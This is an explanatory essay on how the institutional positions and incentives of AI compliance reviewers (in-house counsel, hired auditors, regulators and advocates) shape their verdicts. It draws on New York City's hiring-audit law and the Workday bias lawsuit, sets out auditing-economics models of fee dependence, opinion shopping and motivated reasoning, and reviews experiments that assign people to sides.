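# How a Reviewer's Institutional Position Shapes AI Compliance Assessments

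## Who reviews AI systems and whom they answer to

An AI compliance assessment checks whether an AI system meets a requirement, which may come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own safety policy. It ends in an adequacy judgment, a verdict on whether the system meets the requirement. In-house lawyers, auditors, government officials and advocates for the people the system scores or turns away all make these judgments. They may disagree because they know different things or because they answer to different people.

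Hiring software is a useful example because all of these reviewers have worked on it. In June 2025 Workday (2025), a maker of personnel software, announced two "third party accreditations" of its AI governance programme. One was a certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The other was an attestation that the programme aligns with the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. Workday was already defending a lawsuit filed in 2023 by Derek Mobley, who alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools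 on notice*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether the software discriminates.

The certifiers and Mobley do not contradict each other, because the certifiers looked at how Workday governs its AI, while Mobley complains about what the software did to him.

### Four reviewers of one hiring tool

Suppose an employer in New York City uses a tool of this kind to rank applicants. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits this unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Four people might have a view on whether the tool is good enough.

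An employer's in-house counsel is on its payroll, hired by management and advising it, usually in confidence. Counsel sees more than any outsider and can read the vendor contract, internal test results and complaints, and question the recruiters. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA counts that access as a strength of self-assessment, but adds that organisations evaluating themselves "may be more forgiving than external evaluators". If counsel clears a tool that turns out to discriminate, the company pays, perhaps years later, and several people share the blame, whereas if counsel blocks a harmless tool, the colleagues who wanted it find out the same day. Strict insiders can lose their colleagues' goodwill and even their jobs. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues say Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them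 from publishing critiques of large language models.

The employer or the vendor picks the outside auditor, who works for a fee. New York City's rules under Local Law 144 exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. The auditor sees mostly what the client provides, and the report goes back to the client. In the city's own example, the vendor supplies the applicant data. An auditor who is too strict may not get next year's contract, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore labels auditors selected by the audited company "lenient for re-selection". The label appears in a table of idealised auditor types and comes from the general auditing literature; the paper did not measure it for AI. Being too lenient can harm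 an auditor's reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, but the fines under Local Law 144 fall on the employer. They are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately.

The regulator is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which is funded by taxpayers and whose officials answer to the city government. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites complaints about employers who skip the audit, and the department also reads the summaries that employers post. The department faces mild consequences for missing violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department, which the law firm DLA Piper summarised for its clients in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed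 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32, found at least 17 potential problems, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations. If the department wrongly accuses an employer, the employer can fight the penalty before an administrative tribunal. The department had hardly run that risk, since Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

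An employer's fee cannot explain why the department found one problem and the Comptroller found 17, since both offices are public. The Comptroller attributed the gap to the department's staff not using their own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. An office auditing an agency also has its own reasons to look hard for problems.

An affected-party advocate reviews the tool on behalf of the people it ranks. Examples include Mobley and his lawyers, and Gerchick and colleagues, who come from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities. No employer or vendor appoints or pays these advocates, and they see the least of any reviewer. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' websites for audits and collected 116, all public documents. A plaintiff can demand internal records, but only if the claims survive. Advocates report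 to the public, to their members or to a court. A false alarm can damage their credibility or lose them a case and the money they spent on it. A missed problem hurts the applicants, who will probably never trace it back to the advocate. An advocate's position can also bias the review, because a group that exists to fight discrimination has little to gain from announcing that it found none.

### First, second and third parties

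First-party reviewers are employees of the organisation that builds or uses the system, including its lawyers. Second-party reviewers are outsiders under contract to that organisation. Third-party reviewers are outsiders who have no contract with it, such as regulators, journalists or advocacy groups. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines the terms along these lines. By that definition a New York bias auditor is a second party, although the same paper calls the New York audits "third-party".

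Standards for management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation pursues its aims, classify audits differently from AI auditing. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a first-party audit is one that the organisation conducts itself or has someone conduct on its behalf, so a hired consultant can count as first-party. A second party is somebody with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. A third party is an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a government agency. Workday, for example, "proactively partnered", in its own words, with the firm Schellman to certify its programme. This is a third-party audit under ISO's definitions but a second-party audit in the terminology of AI auditing. Workday therefore used "third party" correctly by ISO's convention, but a reader who knew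 only the AI auditing terms would have misunderstood it.

Auditors described as "third-party" may be under contract with the company they audit, and this use of the label is sometimes disputed. Two researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, as its contractors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that when pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", members of the research community protested in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees had co-written it. Work on the largest AI developers also uses the term loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "third-party" to auditors who work under contract with the developer. That usage would also cover embedded evaluators, the outside reviewers who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

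### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reviewer is independent in fact when nobody influences their judgment, and independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew the reviewer's ties would believe that nobody does. Either can exist without the other. A consultant may give an honest verdict on a client who provides half her income, but few people would trust it. An inspector with no visible tie to a company may be hoping for a job there.

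Rules on reviewers' independence tend to address its appearance, because outsiders can check a reviewer's ties but not whether its judgment is impartial. New York's definition requires an auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", which nobody can verify from outside, and also lists forbidden ties, which anyone with the paperwork could verify. The list does not mention the audit fee. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, protects reviewers differently depending on whether they work inside or outside the platform. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes organisational safeguards for a platform's compliance officer and a conflict-of-interest check for the outside auditor.

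Independence is also of little use if a reviewer cannot run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires not only independent judgment but also the capability to carry out and repeat tests and the means to continue over time. Its example is a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model. The report credits the Kenyans as co-authors, but they did not control the evaluation.

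### The six steps of an assessment

An assessment has six steps: choosing the scope, choosing the standard, gathering evidence, setting the decision threshold, wording the finding, and publishing it. Different parties can control different steps, and the reviewer's position can affect any of them.

The choice of scope can decide an audit's result before anyone looks at data. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the New York audits measure only disparate impact, a gap in outcomes between groups regardless of intent, and only by race and gender. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. A tool could go through the New York audit without being tested for disparate impact by age or disability. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law also leaves open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole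 hiring process around it. The client may have a say in the scope. Raji and colleagues report that pymetrics helped frame the questions for its own audit.

The reviewer then compares the evidence against a standard, which is a set of requirements. ISO's guidelines allow the standard to be anything from a statute to the company's own policies. Even a statute leaves room for the reviewer's judgment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out audit criteria for Local Law 144 that came partly from the text of the law and partly from the auditors' own experience of testing systems. The criteria would presumably have been different if the auditors had had different experience.

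Access matters most when auditors gather evidence. The central figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The arithmetic is simple, but the records behind it are often poor. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that auditors complained of trouble getting data and concludes that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In the ACLU team's collection, 16% of audit reports used made-up test data, in some cases applicant scores from a random number generator, and 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

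Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much those gaps could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown sex, and all of them might be women, the women's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*).

If the example above also included 25 applicants of unknown sex and the men's rate stayed fixed, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. Among the real ratios for which the team could calculate this, 70% might have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the applicants with missing data belong to a single group, which the team thinks is unlikely. If they resemble the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

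Two reviewers who agree on everything discussed so far can still reach different verdicts. If both put the chance that the tool breaks the law at 30%, one may clear it and the other may not, because they have different decision thresholds. A decision threshold is the probability of a breach above which a reviewer declares a system inadequate. A reviewer who suffers more from false alarms has reason to set the threshold higher. Local Law 144 has no pass mark to guide reviewers. Many people borrow the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though the agency that enforces job discrimination law calls it "merely a rule of thumb". In the ACLU team's collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and none of them failed under the law because of it.

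The auditor's wording also affects how readers understand the numbers. One auditor in the collection declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published audit in which that auditor said a tool had "failed." The auditor may be lenient, but it is equally possible that clients with bad results did not publish them.

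The company usually controls what is published. Results of internal reviews seldom become public; Amazon's decision to abandon a hiring algorithm, after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, is one of the few that made the news. HireVue, a screening company, put its hired auditor's full report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues write that big AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on non-public information. New York law requires employers to post no more than a summary, and some later replaced theirs with a new one at the same web address. Employers also decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

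### When an assessment has a right answer

Some requirements are matters of fact, such as whether the last audit is less than a year old or whether the summary gives the number of applicants in each group. Others are contested standards. NTIA's list of questions for an AI audit includes whether the system has mitigated risks "to a sufficient degree", and honest, competent people can disagree about what is sufficient. NTIA also relays a commenter's advice that auditors who could be liable for false assurance should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would make audits more reliable, but it would also steer them away from much of what job applicants care about.

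When two reviewers measure the same quantity on the same data and get different numbers, at least one of them is wrong, and if the errors repeatedly favor whoever is paying, the reviews are biased. Disagreement over a contested standard does not prove bias on its own. A company lawyer who passes a tool and an advocate who fails it may both be reasoning well from different views of how much risk applicants should bear. Researchers can still test whether position affects such verdicts by randomly assigning reviewers to the two sides. If their verdicts then divide by side, the assignment caused the split, although the experiment cannot show which side was right.

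Even a requirement that looks like pure measurement can involve interpretation. The city's impact ratio always compares a group with the most successful group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors had read the definition differently.

The City of New York's own worked example has a similar weakness. The tool selects 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women in the sample data, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rules also let an auditor leave any group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact-ratio calculation, and 17 people out of 2,571 are well under that. An auditor could therefore follow the rules and either include the small groups, which puts the lowest ratio below the four-fifths line, or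 exclude them, which puts it at 0.806, above the line.

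## Theories of why position changes a verdict

When the rules leave a choice open, as New York City's do with small groups of applicants, the auditor has to make it. Four theories explain why that choice might depend on who the auditor works for. One reviewer may face worse consequences for being wrong than another. A reviewer may want the client's business next year. The client may try several reviewers until one gives a favourable verdict. Or the reviewer may sincerely come to believe whatever suits the side that pays. Only a reviewer who is trying to keep the client has to knowingly hide anything, so rules aimed at corrupt auditors might miss much of the problem.

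### Different costs of error

A reviewer can raise a false alarm, by failing a system that meets the requirement, or miss a breach, by passing a system that does not. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability of a breach, C_fa the cost to the reviewer of a false alarm, and C_miss the cost to the reviewer of a missed breach. Failing the system costs the reviewer (1 − *p*) × C_fa on average, and passing it costs *p* × C_miss. A reviewer who wants to keep these costs down will fail the system when passing it would cost more, which happens when

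*p* > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold.

Suppose two reviewers read the same file and both put the probability of a breach at 0.2. A false alarm would bring either of them 5 units of trouble. One is a company lawyer who would share the blame for a missed breach with several colleagues, so a miss would bring her 10 units. Her threshold for failing the system is therefore a probability of 5/15, or 0.33, and she passes it. The other is an outsider who signs the report alone. A missed breach would bring him 45 units, so his threshold is 5/50, or 0.10, and he fails it. Both are honest, and neither has misread the evidence. Failing the system would bring each of them 4 units of trouble on average, while passing it would bring her 2 and him 9.

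These two reviewers will agree about any system whose probability of a breach is below 0.10 or above 0.33. If different stakes fully explain why reviewers' verdicts differ, reviewers should disagree only about intermediate cases. They should also give the same probability when asked for one instead of a verdict.

The expected penalty for missing a breach depends on how likely anyone is to trace the miss to the reviewer. A penalty of 45 imposed only two times in nine averages 10 per miss, so two reviewers who face the same nominal penalty can have thresholds of 0.10 and 0.33. Rejected job applicants seldom learn why a tool rejected them, which probably keeps the expected penalty low for everyone who reviews hiring software.

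Changes in the law can move the threshold too. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a 1995 US statute on securities fraud. Before the statute, investors could collect their whole loss from an auditor who was only partly to blame, but afterwards the auditor owed only its own share. If the outsider with the threshold of 0.10 faces a cost of 45 that is entirely legal liability, and a court would find him 20% to blame, the change cuts his cost to 9 and raises his threshold to 0.36, so he passes the file he would have failed.

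The formula assumes that people weigh losses in proportion to their probability. Moore and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people who must choose between a sure loss and a possible larger one tend to take the gamble. An auditor who fails a client loses income and goodwill immediately, while one who passes it risks disgrace at some unknown date. Real thresholds may therefore be higher than the formula implies.

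The appropriate threshold would come from putting everyone's losses into the formula, including those of the people the system affects. A reviewer's private losses can push the threshold too low as well as too high, so the stricter reviewer is not necessarily right. For example, a reviewer who suffers only for missed breaches has reason to fail nearly everything. Pritchard argues that potentially massive liability for auditors may also weaken two other incentives for good audits, reputation and regulation.

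### Dependence on future fees

For a hired auditor, the main cost of failing a client may be losing the client. The standard economic account of this comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, and a companion paper of the same year. DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is one of the two most cited definitions in the field, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*. As a formula,

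audit quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

The probability of discovery depends on skill, effort and access, and the probability of reporting depends on independence. An auditor who finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 0.45, as does one who finds half and reports 90% of those. Training could raise the first auditor's quality to at most 0.50, because she already finds nearly everything, but it could raise the second's to as much as 0.90.

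*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains how DeAngelo connects reporting to money. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Rival firms know that the winner will earn a surplus later, so they bid below cost for the first year, a practice known as low-balling. If the first audit costs 100 and each later one costs 70, the winner might charge 70 for the first and 85 for each of the next two. It loses 30, then earns 15 twice, and breaks even if interest is ignored. The later surplus is a quasi-rent, meaning income that pays back an earlier investment. At the end of the first year, a client can threaten to leave, which would cost the auditor the 30 it still expects to earn.

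But the auditor's other clients give it a reason to report a breach. They may leave if the auditor hides one and is found out, and DeAngelo treats the income from them as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Suppose each client is worth 30, the chance of exposure is 5%, every other client would leave after exposure, and the client in question would certainly leave if the auditor reported the breach. A firm with 10 clients would lose 30 by reporting, but its expected loss from hiding the breach is only 13.5, which is 5% of the 270 from the other nine. A firm with 100 clients has an expected loss of 148.5 from hiding it and does better to report. On these figures, reporting becomes the better choice at 22 clients, or at 12 if exposure would also bring a court judgment of 300.

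DeAngelo concludes that bigger audit firms should be more independent. In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) similarly treats diversified fee income as the most important part of an auditor's private incentives. The theory also implies that a firm will yield most to the client that supplies the largest share of its income.

Simunic and Stein found the argument "essentially mechanistic". They wrote that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, and that it was unclear why a bigger bond would make an auditor better at discovering breaches. Moore and colleagues add that studies of firm size have been inconclusive, and that a firm with hundreds of clients still assigns particular partners to each one. Even if the firm has a large collateral bond, a partner whose career rests on a single account has almost none of her own.

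Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron is a difficult case for DeAngelo's theory. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards. Moore and colleagues report that the firm's senior management overruled this group's recommendations on Enron. Andersen had about as large a collateral bond as an auditor could have, so if the bond worked as DeAngelo described, senior management should have been the people most eager to protect it. This one scandal does not refute the theory, which is about averages.

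Moore and colleagues cite research finding that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which is some evidence that clients punish strictness. The link between low-balling and leniency is less certain, since they cite studies on both sides. Clients can also offer auditors jobs. Moore and colleagues say auditors at all levels often take jobs with the companies they audit, and they considered the limits that the 2002 US Sarbanes-Oxley Act put on such moves minimal and insufficient.

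An auditor can depend on repeat business without becoming lenient if someone other than the client decides whether to renew the contract. In Stein and colleagues' table of idealised auditor types, auditors appointed by a public body also want reselection, but they earn it through quality.

AI developers mostly make that decision themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the companies training the most advanced general-purpose models largely control who tests them, who pays and which results are released. They add that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of these companies. A collateral bond works poorly in that setting. With the figures above, an evaluator with four clients would have 90 at stake with the other three, and the chance of exposure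 would have to exceed one in three before reporting became the more profitable choice. An evaluator funded by grants would have less to lose, and so might one whose reputation brings in work from outside the AI industry.

### Choosing among honest opinions

A client can get a biased verdict from unbiased reviewers by choosing which opinion to publish. Suppose a company asks three auditors for an opinion and publishes the most favourable one. Each auditor is right on average but makes random errors. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, the published opinion will be too favourable by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

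Two opinions differ on average by 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations. Three opinions form three pairs, and the gaps within those pairs always add up to twice the distance between the highest and lowest opinions. That distance therefore averages 1.5 × 1.13, or about 1.69. Errors are as likely to be high as low, so the highest opinion is on average half that distance above the truth, or about 0.85 standard deviations. The higher of two opinions averages 0.56 above the truth, and the highest of five averages 1.16.

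Suppose a hiring tool's true impact ratio is 0.78 and the employer wants to publish a figure above 0.80. Honest auditors' estimates vary around the true ratio with a standard deviation of 0.03, because they sample different records or fill gaps in the data differently. One auditor has about a 25% chance of producing a figure above 0.80. With three auditors, there is about a 58% chance that at least one will, and the highest of the three figures averages about 0.805. If the employer commissions up to three audits one at a time and stops at the first figure above 0.80, it will pay for 2.3 audits on average. It may sincerely believe that the lower figures were mistaken.

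Auditors who work from the same records tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the client's gain from choosing among their opinions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the best of three opinions is only about 0.42 standard deviations too favourable. Readers could correct for the selection if they knew how many opinions the client had bought, but usually only the client knows that.

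Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modeled this for credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In the model, companies selling financial assets can look at several ratings and disclose only the best. Rating agencies give similar answers for simple assets, so companies have little reason to shop until an asset is complex enough for the answers to differ substantially. The same is true in the hiring example. If the auditors' standard deviation were 0.005 instead of 0.03, the best of three would gain the employer only 0.004, which would hardly justify a second fee. AI systems may be especially open to opinion shopping where the requirement is contested, such as whether a company has reduced risks sufficiently, because honest reviewers' answers will then differ the most.

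Opinion shopping also includes choosing a reviewer before the review starts. If auditors are known to have different decision thresholds, a client can hire a lenient one and publish whatever the auditor finds. Strict auditors lose business, and the market becomes more lenient without any auditor changing their standards. From outside, this looks just like auditors bending to please clients, but an auditor chosen for leniency would have given the same verdict whoever was paying. If an official assigned auditors to clients at random, and the clients still paid and rehired them, this would remove the leniency that came from shopping but not the leniency that came from wanting next year's fee.

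### Moral seduction and its critics

Moore and colleagues wrote their paper after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and many other companies. Economic models generally assumed that an auditor chooses between an honest audit and collusion with the client's managers. Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most auditors who approve bad accounts do not notice the pressures that have gradually slanted their conclusions. They call this process "moral seduction".

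Someone with a stake in a conclusion looks for evidence that supports it and examines contrary evidence more critically. Auditing makes this easier because the client has already drawn up the accounts and the auditor only has to approve them. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to endorse a self-serving proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. A reviewer who checks an AI developer's own test report is in much the same situation.

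Later audits can then make things worse. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. A year later the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it in time. By the fourth, the auditor and client are actively covering up, though the auditor never decided to become corrupt. This sequence is a hypothesis, and it makes the testable prediction that sudden lapses should be rarer than gradual ones.

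The paper has no equations, but a small calculation shows how its theory differs from one in which reviewers disagree because errors have different consequences for them. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a system is in breach, a probability of 0.2, then sees three pieces of evidence that should each double the odds and three that should each halve them. An impartial reviewer ends where she began. A motivated reviewer, who unknowingly gives the incriminating evidence half its proper weight, multiplies the odds by 1.41 each time instead of 2 and ends with a probability of about 0.08. If both use a threshold of 0.10, the impartial reviewer fails the system and the motivated one passes it. Because they disagree about the probability of a breach and not the threshold, asking them for probabilities would expose the disagreement instead of removing it.

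Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* put a hypothetical case to eighty experienced auditors and found them reluctant to warn investors about a failing client because they feared the warning would make it collapse. The paper attributes this to unintentional bias, but the evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because an unbiased auditor who expects a false alarm to bankrupt a healthy client has a high C_fa and might hold back for that reason.

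Accountants replied that their professional standards protect them. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have meant it, but if the bias is unconscious, a biased auditor would say the same thing just as sincerely.

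Reputation and liability make a stronger defence. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997) argued that an accounting firm that compromises its independence risks all its audit fees, which for the six largest firms together exceeded $6 billion in 1996. Those firms had also spent more than $1 billion in 1993 on judgments, settlements and legal defence. The report found no signs that selling consulting and other services to audit clients had compromised auditors. At most three of 610 claims against the six firms alleged that it had. Antle and colleagues wrote the report for the AICPA four years before Enron collapsed.

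Moore and colleagues accept that firms want to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, but doubt that a distant and uncertain penalty can outweigh the immediate reward of keeping a client happy, especially for an individual auditor. They also think that searching case files for proof of corrupt intent is the wrong test, because an auditor who does not know she is biased will never write an incriminating memo. They compare this search to trying to prove that smoking caused one particular smoker's lung cancer.

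That is a fairly good answer to the figure of three claims in 610, since a lawsuit contains only what the plaintiff's lawyers hope to prove. But it also means that no single case could count against moral seduction, so testing the theory requires comparing groups of reviewers in different positions. The evidence for real auditors was incomplete in 2006, when Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to hire and fire makes audits worse, and that studies of consulting fees disagreed.

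Nelson (2006) replied in the same journal, in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, that Moore and colleagues had paid too little attention to how recent US reforms changed the incentives of audit clients as well as auditors. A client with more to fear from false accounts should put less pressure on its auditor. Nelson wanted more research on the reforms' effects, intended and unintended. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's to defend a system it profited from. The industry may have done so, but that is not evidence against Nelson's argument.

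### Remedies for each mechanism

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but its value depends on what the parties disclose. Listing every opinion that a client bought would largely defeat selective publication. Disclosing only that the client paid the auditor helps much less, and Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can backfire. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to give biased advice, and the people they advise find it hard to discount that advice by the right amount.

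Random assignment prevents clients from choosing their reviewers. Under pooled payment, companies pay into a common fund, which pays the reviewers. Each measure is weaker alone, because a client who chooses the reviewer can reward leniency even when the fund pays, and a client who directly pays a randomly assigned reviewer may still find ways to reward or punish. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined the two measures.

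Moore and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a company hires an audit firm for a fixed period of perhaps five years, cannot dismiss it, and then must switch to another. The auditor cannot hope for a renewal, and the new firm has no past decisions to defend. But if DeAngelo is right about the learning curve, each new firm will have to learn the business from scratch and may find fewer breaches at first. Moore and colleagues note that research on compulsory rotation is mixed.

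They also describe Joshua Ronen's proposal to replace compulsory audits with compulsory insurance against misleading accounts. The insurer would hire the auditor and pay for whatever the auditor missed, so it would have reason to choose a careful one. The scheme would change both who picks the reviewer and who bears the cost of a missed breach.

Countering moral seduction requires a kind of audience that liability does not provide. Moore and colleagues argue that people reason more self-critically when they must justify themselves to respected experts whose views they cannot guess, but auditors usually answer to clients and bosses whose views they know well. A panel of several reviewers could provide the right audience, unless the same client hires them all.

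| Remedy | Different costs of error | Dependence on future fees | Choice among opinions | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Partly: published probabilities and thresholds explain the split | Little: the tie remains | Yes, if it covers every opinion the client bought | Little, and it may backfire |
| Random assignment | Partly: clients cannot seek out high thresholds | Yes, if the client cannot reward the auditor later | Yes, if the client gets only one opinion | Partly: long relationships do not form |
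| Pooled payment | Partly: a false alarm costs the reviewer less | Yes, if the client also loses the choice of auditor | No, if the client still chooses | Partly: the reviewer has less reason to side with the client |
| Liability | Yes: a missed breach costs the reviewer more | Partly: it offsets the lost fees | Little: each reviewer was honest | Little: reviewers do not notice their own bias |
| Several reviewers | Partly, if they answer to different people | Little, if one client hires them all | Yes, if every verdict counts; otherwise it makes shopping easier | Yes, if they do not share a side |

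## Experiments that assign people a side

Random assignment can also test these theories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out that both sides in court look for experts likely to support them, so opposing experts may disagree because of how they were chosen. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a selection effect, whereas an allegiance effect is a shift that occurs after experts are hired. Randomly assigning experts to sides removes the selection effect.

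### When people learn their side

In one of the best-known experiments, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of participants negotiate a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* reports that both members of each pair received the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which the motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each predicted how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned an extra dollar for coming within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. The pair then had half an hour to settle. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the players, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees.

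Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. Others read it and predicted the award before learning which side they were on. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, even though everyone had the same facts and the same reason to want a good deal by the time they negotiated, so wanting to win doesn't fully explain the difference. Autor notes that the difference seemed to vanish once the analysis accounted for how differently the two players saw the case. People therefore seem to become biased while reading, when they decide which facts matter, and apparently find it harder to distort an impartial estimate they have already made.

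Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Players who knew their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. They still count the replication as successful, which seems generous. They also found that the way players weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement. This fits with the bias entering during reading, but the finding can be no more certain than the small effect it explains.

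Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that, in earlier experiments with this case, people assigned the plaintiff's side predicted awards almost twice as large as people assigned the defendant's side did. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 98 MBA students. In 26 ordinary pairs, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 65% of pairs settled. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap fell to $4,676, and 96% of pairs settled.

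Babcock and colleagues concluded that the exercise had eliminated the bias, but with only 23 pairs, the true remaining gap could be anywhere from below zero to about $16,600. The instructions also warned students that the judge's ruling is often worse than people in their position expect, so some may have moderated their predictions because the instructions suggested it. In earlier work, just telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they wouldn't be biased themselves.

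An accident claim depends largely on facts, whereas compliance reviewers often have to decide how a rule applies. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested a legal question on 391 students at two leading US law schools. The students held mock Supreme Court appeals about insider trading in groups of three, where one argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one acted as the judge. Each then predicted anonymously who would win. About 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges. The gap between the two groups of advocates was 30 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 41).

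Spamann notes that a gap of that size could arise even if 70% of the students were unaffected by their assigned side. The gap also doesn't show which side was wrong, because nobody knew the true odds.

Most of the students learned their side in class, no more than about 40 minutes before making their prediction. In one semester they learned it five days before, and the gap was much the same, at 29 points. Spamann did not randomise the timing, but cites a study by Eigen and Listokin that found similar bias in law students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a case. In two semesters, half the students saw a reminder that they were now neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among those who learned their side in class and saw no reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

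### Paying people to be accurate in private

People might also tell their side what it wants to hear without believing it. Moore and colleagues checked for this in their 2010 experiments. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everybody the same packet about a company. Each agent gave the client a valuation, then wrote a private one that only the experimenter would see. The instructions asked for an impartial figure, and agents earned $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of eight professors, who had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

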